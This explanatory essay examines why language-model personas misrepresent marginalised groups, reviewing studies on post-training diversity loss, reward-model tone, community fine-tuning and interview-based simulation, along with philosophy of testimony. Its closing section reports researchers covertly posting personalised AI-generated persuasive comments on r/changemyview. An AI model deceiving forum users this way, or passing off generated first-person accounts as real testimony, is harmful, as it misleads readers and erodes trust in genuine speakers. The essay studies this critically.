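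They then trained four small models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models gave matching answers more often than people from the same demographic group did, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After training on about 3,000 examples with ordinary cross-entropy loss, the median ratio for every model on every survey was within 10% of the human level. These were multiple-choice answers, so the result doesn't show that free text about someone's life would become equally varied, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that cross-entropy loss inherently makes answers less varied.

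Wang and colleagues' claim is partly true when data are scarce. If the true split of answers is 60/30/10 and two training runs produce 70/20/10 and 50/40/10, the runs are exactly right on average. But the chance that two answers from the same run agree is 54% in the first and 42% in the second, an average of 48%, compared with 46% for the true split. Random errors therefore make answers slightly more alike even when they cancel out in the average. Skobelev and colleagues show that systematic errors can make answers either more or less varied. One of their four models became much less varied with a small amount of training before it recovered. A group that has written little online may suffer from this more than others.

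One more likely cause is a low sampling temperature. In the earlier next-word example, a temperature of 0.5 turned probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent into about 78, 20 and 2 percent, which happens even if training has gone perfectly. Anyone who lowers the temperature to get tidier text therefore also gets fewer minority views. But this can't explain Wang and colleagues' own results, because they ran their main tests at a temperature of 1.0.

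Missing information about authors can partly explain both outsider imitation and flattening. Suppose outsiders know mainly the majority view and write about the group in the proportions 90/8/2. If members wrote only 17% of the labelled text, as in the example about blindness, the best possible prediction is a blend of about 85/12/3. A model that learned this blend perfectly would have the lowest achievable loss and would still flatten the group's views.

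### What post-training removes

Post-training is the remaining possible cause. Wang and colleagues included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored to show that flattening also occurs without alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model's behaviour match human values. But this model had still been fine-tuned on generated conversations from which its makers had removed the moralising. Those conversations could have given it a narrow range of answers, so the result doesn't rule out post-training as a whole.

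*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) provides a more direct test by comparing five pairs of related small open models, with one model in each pair aligned and the other not. One task was to name the colour that goes best with each of 199 words. People who did this twice matched their own answers more closely than other people's, which indicates real differences between individuals. The researchers looked for the same pattern among 150 simulated people per model. Another task asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and used the answers to estimate whether a population holds more than one concept of a finch.

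No model matched human diversity on colours, and only a few unaligned models did so on concepts. Alignment significantly lowered diversity in both tasks, except for the Gemma pair in some settings. Most of the unaligned models also fell short, so alignment can't be the whole explanation. Personas that specified race, gender, age, home town and job did less to increase diversity than random Wikipedia sentences, even when the words in those sentences were shuffled. The tasks have little to do with anyone's life story, and all the models had only seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not apply to large ones.

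Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, located the loss more precisely. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt at each stage and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. "Think" is a version that reasons before it answers, and "Instruct" answers directly. The figures are percentages of the original model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

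| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining at the end | 38 | 34 |

The two versions went through the same kinds of training but lost their diversity at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, since Think's example answers came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model and regained some of the variety. Think lost 78% of its diversity on a set of prompts about contested values, among its steepest losses, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model to voice several opinions within a group.

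On story prompts, Think's vocabulary became much more varied while its stories grew more alike in meaning. A researcher who skims 50 generated interviews could easily mistake the varied wording for the voices of different people.

This also explains why two studies report seemingly opposite effects of adding training examples. Skobelev and colleagues found that more examples bring a model's diversity closer to the human level, whereas *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that more post-training examples reduce it, and that larger models lose more. In both cases the model comes to match its examples. Survey answers from thousands of people are varied, and the usual post-training examples are much less so. A larger model can fit either kind more closely, so increasing model size alone won't fix flattening.

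Human raters narrow the range further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, where "typical" means that a model without post-training gives it a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues then worked out what happens when training rewards this taste. Among answers of equal merit, a share of p becomes proportional to p^γ, with

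γ = 1 + αk.

α is the strength of the raters' taste, estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the reference model, and k is how strongly training optimises for the reward. An exponent of 2 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, so a 60/30/10 split of views becomes 78/20/2. With α at 0.57 and k at 10, the exponent is 6.7 and 99% of the answers give the majority view. Real training may not reach these theoretical end points.

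The minority views may still be recoverable. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers at once, each with its probability, and in creative writing this restored about two-thirds of the original model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes after training can't solve the problem alone, but that conclusion is too broad because they tested only switching off a model's reasoning. Even a full recovery would only restore what the model learned before post-training. In the running example, that is the outsiders' blend of 85/12/3, not the group's own 60/30/10.

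Persona prompts are meant to make a model express opinions other than its usual ones, but post-training can also weaken its ability to do so. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose the favoured side almost every time by default. With more training, they also became worse at arguing the other side on request. Mostly they could no longer tell which of two answers expressed it. A little extra training at recognising both sides raised Llama 3.1's success at following such requests from near zero to over 90%, and it largely kept its default opinion. Commercial post-training is far less one-sided, so the experiment shows a possible mechanism but doesn't estimate how large the effect is in products.

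### Ratings and the cheerful tone

Post-training may also explain why generated posts are so upbeat. Developers often use people's ratings to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then train the language model to earn high scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" As expected, positive words scored higher, but most of the models also distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones.

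When the question was about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. Reward models therefore give higher scores to words whose tone suits the question, not always to cheerful ones. This fits the earlier results on personas, in which models wrote happy introductions for social media and GPT-3 wrote gloomy text when asked about stress.

The ratings show only a weak preference for cheerful answers, but training can greatly amplify it. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers people prefer are slightly more joyful and loving, and slightly less angry, than the ones they reject, but sentiment alone hardly predicts the choice. If cheerful answers earn Δ more reward than otherwise equal ones, training multiplies the odds of a cheerful answer by up to e^(kΔ). When k is 10 and Δ is 0.5, this factor is about 148, which is enough to turn an even split into 99%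 cheerful answers.

This account is plausible but lacks direct proof. A proper test would score the tone of persona posts from the same model before and after post-training, and neither study did that.

Christian and colleagues also found that reward models gave very low scores to some names for groups, including "homosexuals" and "Black people". They suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe examples that raters reject. If so, training could discourage blunt talk about being gay or Black more than pleasant generalities. However, the researchers tested isolated words and short phrases, not life stories.

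### When one label has to explain everything

Essentialising begins with the prompt. If a prompt contains only the words "a Black woman", the model can use only her race and gender to make her answer different from anyone else's. Asked for a comment on a friend's post, GPT-4 produced "Hey sis" for a Black woman and "Hey buddy" for a white man. Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers differed more between identities than the outsiders' imitations did. Prompts that give little more than a label probably also explain the racial vocabulary in generated self-descriptions.

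Flattening makes this worse. Statisticians divide the total variation in a set of answers into two parts:

total variation = variation within groups + variation between groups.

Suppose that the variation in people's opinions is 1.00 within groups and 0.05 between them. Group membership then accounts for about 5% of the total. If a model reduces the variation within groups to 0.30 and leaves the variation between them unchanged, membership accounts for 14%. If it also exaggerates the variation between groups to 0.20, the share rises to 40%. A reader of the generated answers would conclude that identity explains a great deal about people's opinions, when it actually explains very little.

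Some researchers use identity labels only to get a wider spread of answers, for instance to anticipate how people might misuse an app. Wang and colleagues tested whether the labels are necessary for this. They prompted the models with races, genders, ages and disabilities, as well as political leanings, personality types, star signs and short invented biographies that mention things like a cat named George. Every model could reach its widest range of answers without the demographic labels. The biographies usually produced the most variety, though partly because the answers repeated details from them. Since even star signs can add variety, a wider spread of answers is not evidence that a model contains any information about the people named in the prompt.

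### Fixed by the method or open to choice

Some of these causes belong to the method, and people could change others tomorrow:

| Cause | Faults | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Web text that doesn't identify its authors | Outsider imitation, flattening | Developers, with different data |
| Narrow example answers | Flattening | Developers |
| Raters' taste for typical or upbeat text | Flattening, cheerful tone | Developers |
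| Strong pursuit of a single reward | Flattening | Developers, with a different objective |
| Low temperature | Flattening | Whoever controls the setting |
| A bare label in the prompt | Essentialising, outsider imitation | Whoever writes the prompt |

The first cause is the closest to a fixed limit, because no amount of computing power can reveal who wrote an anonymous post if the post contains no clue. Wang and colleagues therefore exempt from their claim models trained on text linked to its authors' identities, such as a community's own posts.

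Narrowing may be harder to prevent when models are trained to maximise reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward is enough to make a model settle on a few outcomes, even when others are equally good. If so, careful tuning won't preserve minority answers, because the objective doesn't reward keeping them. The narrowing would then result from the objective, which developers choose.

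Dierking and colleagues propose a training method in which the developer specifies a target mix of views for questions on which people reasonably disagree, and the model is penalised when its answers drift from that mix. They proved that, if the strength of the penalty is fixed, every view in the target keeps some share of the answers, however strongly training optimises for reward. In two small trials, the method moved a model's answers closer to the target on one cultural dimension while the model learned to favour one side of a different dimension.

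Someone still has to supply the target mix. A developer could take 60/30/10 from a survey of a large national population, but there may be no survey of a small or hidden group. A developer who guesses the mix is another outsider describing the group.

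## How far better data and newer models close the gap

Researchers have reduced these faults by training models on a community's own posts and by interviewing people at length before simulating them. In the one study that allows a direct comparison, a long interview raised accuracy more than twice as much as replacing GPT-4o with a model from 2026.

### Training on a community's own posts

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Chu, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on tweets about dieting and body image in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (2024; NAACL 2025). They collected 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users, linked users who retweeted each other, and used dense clusters of these links to identify six communities, including one that promotes eating disorders and one that opposes diet culture. Because membership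 depends on what people do online rather than on a label, this method should remove much of the text written by outsiders, such as journalists who mention a community but are unlikely to be in its cluster.

The procedure then had five steps:

1. Strip out links, hashtags and emojis, and keep up to 10,000 tweets per community, choosing those that a separate language model found most predictable.
2. Pair each tweet with an instruction such as "What would you tweet?", so that the tweet becomes the correct answer.
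3. Add 52,000 general examples, so that the model can still follow other instructions.
4. Train one copy of Llama 3 for each community, which took about three hours on four processors.
5. Ask each copy for 1,000 tweets on each of 27 topics, such as fasting, and discard duplicates, gibberish and anything too close to a real tweet.

The first step may already narrow the range of voices, since the oddest tweets are the first to go.

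For comparison, Chu and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3 a prompt containing 250 of the community's tweets, each cut to 20 tokens. This is a much tougher baseline than a bare label. They measured how far each generated set was from the real tweets with the Fréchet distance, which converts texts into lists of numbers and compares both the averages and the spreads. If each text were a single number, with average m and standard deviation s, the squared distance would be

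(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

A set with the right average but too little variety therefore still scores badly.

| Community | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keto and diet | 1.19 | 0.50 | −58% |
| Against diet culture | 0.84 | 0.42 | −50% |
| Body image | 1.25 | 0.74 | −41% |
| Pro-eating-disorder | 1.16 | 0.82 | −29% |
| Healthy lifestyle | 1.11 | 0.82 | −26% |
| Weight-loss drugs | 0.90 | 1.99 | +121% |

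Fine-tuning improved results by 50% and 41% for the two communities with the least data, about 3,000 tweets each, which is encouraging for small groups. But it made results much worse for the weight-loss drugs community, despite its 10,000 tweets, so its effect needs to be checked in each case.

Fine-tuning also did better on most of the other tests. A classifier trained to tell the six communities' real tweets apart scored 0.74 on real tweets, 0.53 on the fine-tuned tweets and 0.40 on the prompted ones. Random guessing would score about 0.17. Fine-tuning brought emotional tone and toxicity closer to those of the real tweets in most communities, too.

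An expert on eating disorders in social media compared 300 pairs of generated tweets for authenticity and preferred the one from the fine-tuned model in 248. No pair contained a real tweet, so the comparison doesn't show whether either tweet in a pair read like a real one. The expert was also not described as a member of any of the communities.

The evidence on harm is thin. Two experts read 360 tweets, a third of them real, and agreed on a category of harm for only 41, which is too few to compare the three sources of tweets with confidence.

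A model that faithfully imitates a community that glorifies starvation will also glorify starvation, so Chu and colleagues restrict access to their code. GPT-3's texts about depression had the opposite problem, since they never mentioned suicide. A developer who wants a model to reflect everything a group writes has to allow output that post-training normally suppresses.

Chu and colleagues also had the fine-tuned models complete a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. The pro-eating-disorder model scored 45.0 for concern about weight and shape, and the anti-diet-culture model scored 13.3. That order is plausible, but any outsider would have guessed it, and no community members filled in the questionnaire to check it. Each model answered every question 50 times and the researchers kept only the majority answer, which removes any disagreement the model had learned.

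### What still distinguishes generated replies

Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, tested how well a computer can pick out generated replies on X. They used Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and political conversations in English and German from the first half of 2023. Each prompt contained three posts with a real user's replies, formatted as if the model had written them, followed by a fourth post to answer. One version had only the prompt, while another was first trained on 5,000 such examples, which took about 100 minutes on one graphics card.

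The prompted replies had more complicated sentences than the human ones and used conjunctions in a distinctive way. They also covered a wider range of topics and sounded more positive. Generated political arguments are therefore overly cheerful, as generated introductions are.

Münker and colleagues then trained classifiers to sort replies into human, fine-tuned and prompted. They report F1 scores, which combine precision P (how many of the replies given a label deserve it) with recall R (how many of the replies that deserve it get it):

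F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best combination of features scored as follows:

| Type of reply | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Prompted | 0.83 | 0.80 |

A classifier that always recognised prompted replies but guessed at random between human and fine-tuned ones would score 0.5 on both of those types. The actual scores of 0.64 to 0.69 are better than that, but well below 1. In English, a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.52 on human replies and 0.50 on fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning had made vocabulary almost useless for telling the two apart.

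The gap that remained after fine-tuning was mostly in style. Style was compared using measures that include readability, complexity, and emotional and moral language, with 1 meaning a perfect match. In German, the similarity between human and generated replies was 0.79 for the prompted model and 0.80 for the fine-tuned one. In English it rose from 0.84 to 0.90. Similarity in how replies were distributed across clusters of meaning rose more in German, from 0.80 to 0.97, and reached 0.96 in English, up from 0.90. The paper concludes that these clusters are where fine-tuned replies still stand out, but its own figures show a larger gap in style. The style comparison uses averages, so it can't show whether the fine-tuned model wrote in as many different styles as people do. The study also didn't select users by identity, so it shows how well fine-tuning captures the way people write on X, not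 how well it captures a marginalised group.

### The Reddit comments that only seemed angrier

One study seems to be an exception to the pattern of cheerful generated text. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues gave Gemini 1.0 Pro, a 2023 model, users' earlier comments from the forum r/science and had it write a user's next comment or fill in one missing from a thread. They concluded that the model understated joy and overstated anger.

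The study's statistics show the opposite of its conclusion, so the apparent reversal of the disability result doesn't need explaining. It could otherwise have been put down to setting, since people argue on r/science and an introduction on social media encourages a cheerful tone.

Jain and colleagues subtract the generated comment's score from the real comment's score, so a negative t-statistic means the real comments scored lower on average. For the missing-comment task, the t-statistic was −29.79 for joy and 42.96 for anger, so the real comments had less joy and more anger than the generated ones. Jain and colleagues seem to have misread the p-values. The p-value for the hypothesis that the difference in joy is zero or negative was 1.00. They treat this as evidence against the hypothesis, but it gives no reason to reject it.

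The results for formality make it unlikely that the subtraction was done the other way round in practice. They have the same pattern of significance as the results for joy, and Jain and colleagues plausibly conclude from them that Gemini was more formal than the users. Reversing the subtraction would support the claim about anger, but it would also mean that Gemini was less formal than people on Reddit, which would be surprising for a chatbot.

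This is weak evidence even when read correctly. The emotion categories were sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise, with none for a neutral remark about a clinical trial. Gemini's comments also matched the real ones on whether anger was present only 54% of the time. Still, the apparent exception is another case of a prompted model sounding happier than the people it imitates, even when it has their own comments to copy.

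### Invented life stories

*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon et al., 2024) describes Anthology, a method that replaces the label in a persona prompt with a life story. The researchers first have a model respond many times to the open-ended request "Tell me about yourself". They then put each story back into a prompt and ask about the character's age, race and so on. They use the answers to select a group of characters that matches the population they want to study, then give those characters the survey.

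This method addresses two known problems. The story is written before the label is assigned, so a character can turn out to be deaf without everything else about her having been generated from that fact. The method can also use models without post-training, which avoids the narrowing that post-training causes. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) lengthens the stories into whole interviews and uses another model to check them for consistency. *Anamnesis* (2026) packages the approach as an open platform that generates the stories, balances the demographics and runs the survey.

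Moon and colleagues report that the method closely approximates human survey results. For a small group, though, it is partly circular, because a model writes the stories and a model also identifies which characters are deaf. If deaf people are scarce in the training data, or appear there mainly in other people's words, longer stories will add detail but not knowledge. Rarity is also a practical problem. If one story in 200 has a deaf narrator, 10,000 stories will yield 50, and a researcher who wants Black deaf women will have only a handful.

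### Interviews with real people

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues used an automated voice interviewer to talk to 1,052 consenting US adults for about two hours each about their childhood, work, health, money and politics. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

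A revised version of the paper compares GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, so it provides evidence about a 2026 model:

| Information given to the model | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, race, gender and politics | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| The person's own short self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The often-quoted 85% for these simulations was the model's accuracy divided by a self-consistency rate like this one, not the share of answers the model got right. The revised ratio for GPT-4o with interviews is 83%.

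The first row of the table is the strongest evidence against persona prompts. Giving everyone the most common answer in the sample would have scored 59.3%, and one of the strongest models of 2026, told a person's demographics and politics, scored only about one point higher. The older GPT-4o, when given an interview, did better than the newer model without one.

Park and colleagues also tested a series of OpenAI models on the interviews of 50 participants. Accuracy rose by five percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Claude Opus 5.5 at 70%. The participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time. Newer models are slowly closing the gap.

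Results by group are mixed. Interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.3% to 63.7% for Black participants and from 56.7% to 65.9% for white participants. With Claude Opus 5.5, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted racial groups was 1.8 points using demographics and 3.6 using interviews. Racial groups also differed by up to 3.7 points in how consistently participants repeated their own answers, which may explain the wider gap, since someone who changes an answer within two weeks is hard to predict. Among sexual orientations, GPT-4o with interviews predicted straight participants least accurately (64.5%) and asexual participants most accurately (72.0%), though there were only about 18 asexual participants.

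The study does not break down its results by disability, and its method would have excluded some disabled people. The interviewer could display subtitles, but participants had to answer aloud, so a deaf woman who signs could have read every question but had no way to reply. The people who dropped out before the second round were also about four points harder to predict than those who stayed, so these figures may not hold for groups that researchers struggle to reach.

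*InterviewSim* (2026) uses interviews already in the public domain, which avoids the cost of new ones but limits it to people whose interviews someone thought worth conducting and publishing.

These tests also can't show whether a model would sound like the person, because all the simulated answers were choices or numbers and no model had to write a post. When Park and colleagues reduced the transcripts to bullet points, removing most of the participants' own phrasing, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Accuracy therefore depended mostly on the facts of people's lives rather than how they described them.

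### When accuracy costs variety

The newer model was more accurate, but its answers varied less. Given only demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 produced answers with 70% of the spread (standard deviation) of people's real answers, whereas GPT-4o had shown little narrowing. Adding interviews and survey answers raised Claude's figure to 87%.

Better prediction can by itself reduce the variety of answers. Suppose 70% of people with a certain profile say yes to a question. A model that always answers yes for them is right 70% of the time but has no variety. A model that says yes at random 70% of the time has the right variety but is correct only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The prompt asked for a prediction of each person's answer, so giving the most likely answer was sensible. Anyone who wants a range of voices has to measure it separately, because a leaderboard based on accuracy will rank the model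 that leaves minorities out higher.

Richer information about a person reduced essentialising. When the model had only a paragraph of self-description, its answers agreed with a demographic prediction more often than with the person, by 15.6 points. When it had the interview and survey answers, it agreed more often with the person, by 3.6 points.

Park and colleagues got further by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' interviews and answers. It reached 75.2% and closed a median of 69% of the gap on eight measures of distortion, compared with 53.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same kind of information but was not fine-tuned. The same fine-tuning with demographics alone reached only 62.2%.

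Several of the researchers co-founded or hold shares in companies that sell simulations, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding those companies. The researchers say their findings do not establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones.

### A convincing test

A convincing test would compare people's writing with a model's writing in response to the same question. For example, several hundred deaf adults could each answer "What happened at your last hospital appointment?" in a post for a forum run by a Deaf association, with the option of signing an answer for translation. A current model would get the same question and the same description of the forum, once with only a label, once with an interview, and once after training on posts by other members. Hearing people would also write imitations, as outsiders did in Wang and colleagues'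 study. Chu and colleagues' comparison lacked a shared question because their models wrote about 27 set topics, while the real tweets were about whatever people chose to post.

Deaf readers would then see pairs of posts, one real and one generated, and pick the real one. If they can't tell, they will be right about half the time. With 400 independent judgements, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so a result of 52% would rule out all but a modest ability to tell the posts apart. If each reader saw many pairs, the study would need more than 400 judgements. Hearing readers should do the same task. If they are right 50% of the time and deaf readers 75%, the model has learned to write what hearing people expect from deaf people, and it would have passed a test with only hearing judges.

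Generated posts could match real ones on average and still leave out some subjects, so the researchers would also list the subjects that members raise and count how often each appears. Suppose 5% of deaf authors say they have stopped seeing doctors. If 5% of a model's posts said this too, the chance that a sample of 100 would all omit it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. With 20 posts the chance is 36%, so a small sample could easily miss the subject. Comparing two random halves of the real posts would show how much the counts differ by chance.

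Park and colleagues already have the interviews needed for a first attempt. Their interviews included the request "tell me all about your health", and about 150 of the participants are Black. Researchers could remove each person's answer, have a current model write a replacement from the rest of the transcript, and ask other Black adults to pick the real one. The participants' consent allows academic use.

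## What a first-person account gives beyond its words

A blind man books a taxi. The driver sees the guide dog and drives off, and the man waits 40 minutes in the rain for another car. He writes three sentences about it on a local forum. The next day somebody asks a language model for a forum post by "a person with blindness", and it generates the same three sentences. This would hardly ever happen in practice, but the case is useful because the two posts have the same tone and detail. If the generated post still lacks something that the man's post has, a better model couldn't add it.

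Suppose the council officer who licenses the town's taxis reads only the generated copy and wants to know which firm was involved. The man who gave the original account could look up the booking on his phone. A model would also name a firm if she asked, but the name would be invented, and an innocent driver could lose his licence if she acted on it. She might also want to apologise or help with a complaint, but there is nobody to apologise to or help.

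A generated copy of a first-person account isn't true even by accident. "Taxi drivers often refuse guide dogs" could be true whoever wrote it, or if nobody did, but "The driver saw my dog" can be true only if "my" refers to someone, and in the copy it refers to no one.

### The argument from testimony

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay by the blogger TsviBT, also starts from two identical texts with different histories. Applied to accounts of a marginalised life, its argument runs roughly as follows:

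1. A first-person account reports something that happened to its author.
2. The author stakes some reputation on the account and can answer questions about it.
3. Readers have a reason to believe the account because such a person stands behind it.
4. Generated text has no such author.
5. Generated text therefore can't give readers the same reason for belief, even if the words are identical.

TsviBT compares readers to a court that wants to cross-examine witnesses and trace each claim to whoever first made it. If Bob and Carol both accuse Alice of dishonesty, but both rely on Eve, there is only one witness. Fifty generated posts about taxis are a more extreme case, because they all trace back to one model and none of them to a passenger.

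Philosophers disagree about why a person's word is a reason for belief. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) argues that a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives you a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. If Moran is right, generated text cannot give you that kind of reason, because a model cannot take responsibility for the truth of what it generates.

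The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out two objections to views like Moran's. The first is that if someone overhears your friend telling you something, their belief seems as well founded as yours, even though your friend gave the assurance only to you. The second is that these views require speakers and hearers to have complex thoughts about each other's intentions, which would prevent young children and some autistic people from learning things on their parents' word. The claim about autistic people's abilities is open to dispute, but a theory with that consequence is awkward to use in defending autistic people's testimony.

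The argument doesn't depend on Moran, because it also works if testimony is just ordinary evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that blind passengers book 10,000 taxi trips and drivers refuse the guide dog on 100 of them. Twenty of those passengers post about it. After the other 9,900 trips, ten passengers post a false complaint, out of malice or confusion. Of the 30 posts, 20 (67%) are true, although drivers refused the dog on only 1% of trips. The posts are informative because passengers are far more likely to write one if a driver has refused the dog.

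Now suppose a model writes a complaint about each of 300 trips picked at random. About three of the complaints, or 1%, will match a real refusal, which is the same rate as for all trips. The officer learns nothing about a trip from reading the complaint, because the model would have generated the same text whatever the driver did.

Two cases from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, support the same conclusion. Fred, who is normally reliable, tells Wilma that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version Fred knows this. In the other he is making it up, and Barney happens to be there. Wilma hears the same words and judges them equally carefully in both, but she seems to gain knowledge only in the first. The difference is in what Fred knows, which she could not have discovered by studying his words.

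Generated text could still be a rough guide to general patterns. A model trained on thousands of blind people's posts might mention taxi refusals often because they are common. The models tested against Reddit were a poor guide even to general patterns, since their disabled characters rarely mentioned work or money. The argument shows only that generated text can't support belief in a particular event the way a witness can.

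### Fiction, anonymous posts, ghostwriting and composites

Fiction doesn't refute the argument, because a novelist doesn't assert that the narrator's experiences happened. But one reader of *LLM-generated text is not testimony* raised a harder example from a live-action fantasy game. The players, speaking in character as wizards, worked out the rules of an imaginary system of magic by solving a logic puzzle. An invented wizard can give a real solution because anyone can check it. Similarly, if a model gives a good reason for paying all teachers equally, the reason is no worse for having no author. The taxi refusal is different because readers can't check it and have to rely on someone who was there.

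Anonymous posts are more of a problem, because their authors may have no reputation to lose. Some philosophers hold that readers need positive reasons to trust a speaker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the random blogger as a standard example of someone we shouldn't simply believe. But a rape survivor who posts anonymously still reports something that happened to her, and she often has good reason to hide her name. If only people with public reputations could testify, the argument would exclude many of the people it is meant to protect.

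Generated accounts can also look as if they have an accountable author. They can collect upvotes under a pseudonym and answer follow-up questions, although researchers who tried simulated interviews complained that the answers lacked concrete detail. The premise about reputation and questioning therefore excludes some human authors and fails to exclude machines. A first-person account needs a person who had the experience and whose answers depend on what they remember. Reputation and questioning help readers judge whether there is such a person.

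An account can be a person's testimony even if they didn't choose the words, as with a ghostwritten memoir. If the blind man reads the generated copy and tells the forum "that is exactly what happened to me", it becomes his testimony even though the text hasn't changed.

TsviBT would disagree with this, since the essay says that generated text "is not your testimony" and that thinking harder about a text can't improve it if you leave it unchanged. That is right about the text's quality, but the man's endorsement still gives readers a new reason to believe the text. TsviBT's better point is that people who think carefully about a generated draft usually find a lot to change. If the man endorsed 20 generated posts in a minute, readers would be right to doubt that he had checked them.

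In a labelled composite, several real accounts become one story. Suppose a charity interviews five blind passengers and publishes the story of "Maria", with a note explaining how it was made. Nobody lived through everything in the story, but each event happened to someone, and the charity can say to whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a comparable example, in which a United Nations commission's report made a claim that no single member had believed beforehand, because each had worked on a different part. The commission still seems to have testified to the claim.

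The charity is also testifying to what its interviewees told it. It would mislead readers if it used Maria as evidence that one person suffers all five problems, since the combination is invented. A model could even draft the story if someone checked each event against the interviews. Without interviews, there would be nothing to check the story against, and Maria would be only a fictional character.

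### Being believed and being understood

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* describes two ways people can be wronged as sources of knowledge. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes a hearer give someone's word too little credit, as when police officers don't believe a witness because he is Black. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts people need to make sense of their own experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it had trouble explaining what was wrong, sometimes even to themselves.

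False accounts could make readers less likely to believe real speakers, even honest ones. Suppose people post 700 accounts of discrimination on a forum and 90% are true. If someone adds 300 generated accounts that readers can't distinguish from the others, only 630 of the 1,000 are true, and a reader's confidence in any one of them should fall from 90% to 63%.

False accounts would harm small groups most. Fifty of them would barely matter among 5,000 posts by parents, but they would make up half of all accounts by blind passengers if only 50 were real. Readers who never wanted to believe a survivor would also have the respectable excuse that a bot probably wrote the post.

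A reader commits testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense if they suspect blind people's posts more than similar posts by sighted people, without evidence that blind people's posts are more often fake. A reader who becomes equally cautious about everyone does not, because the caution comes from the fakes and not from prejudice. In either case, a blind man with a true story has more trouble convincing people.

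The effect on shared concepts is more speculative. TsviBT argues that generated text tends to stay close to what others have already written. New concepts often come from people whose experience doesn't fit the existing ones. Transgender patients needed a phrase like "trans broken arm syndrome" because doctors kept blaming unrelated complaints on their transition. A model can repeat that phrase and might coin another, but it has no medical appointments of its own to reveal the need for one. If stock stories of resilience replace accounts in which people might have described something unfamiliar, new concepts may take longer to emerge.

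According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology*, standpoint theorists hold that marginalised people who engage in political activism are especially likely to understand the conditions of their marginalisation. The claim concerns understanding gained through struggle, so it doesn't make every member of a group an expert. But it implies that replacing activists' accounts with average-sounding text would remove the most informative ones.

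These claims rest on argument rather than measurement. The best-known case, an experiment on Reddit, measured whether people changed their minds about the topic under discussion, but not whether they came to trust real survivors or Black users less.

### Invented witnesses on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, users post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-generated comments on the forum, which had about 3.8 million members and banned undisclosed AI.

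*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft paper, describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. For personalised replies, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. Both kinds used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher reviewed it before it went up.

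| Type of comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% |
| Generic | 17% |
| Fine-tuned on the forum | 9% |
| Human baseline | 3% |

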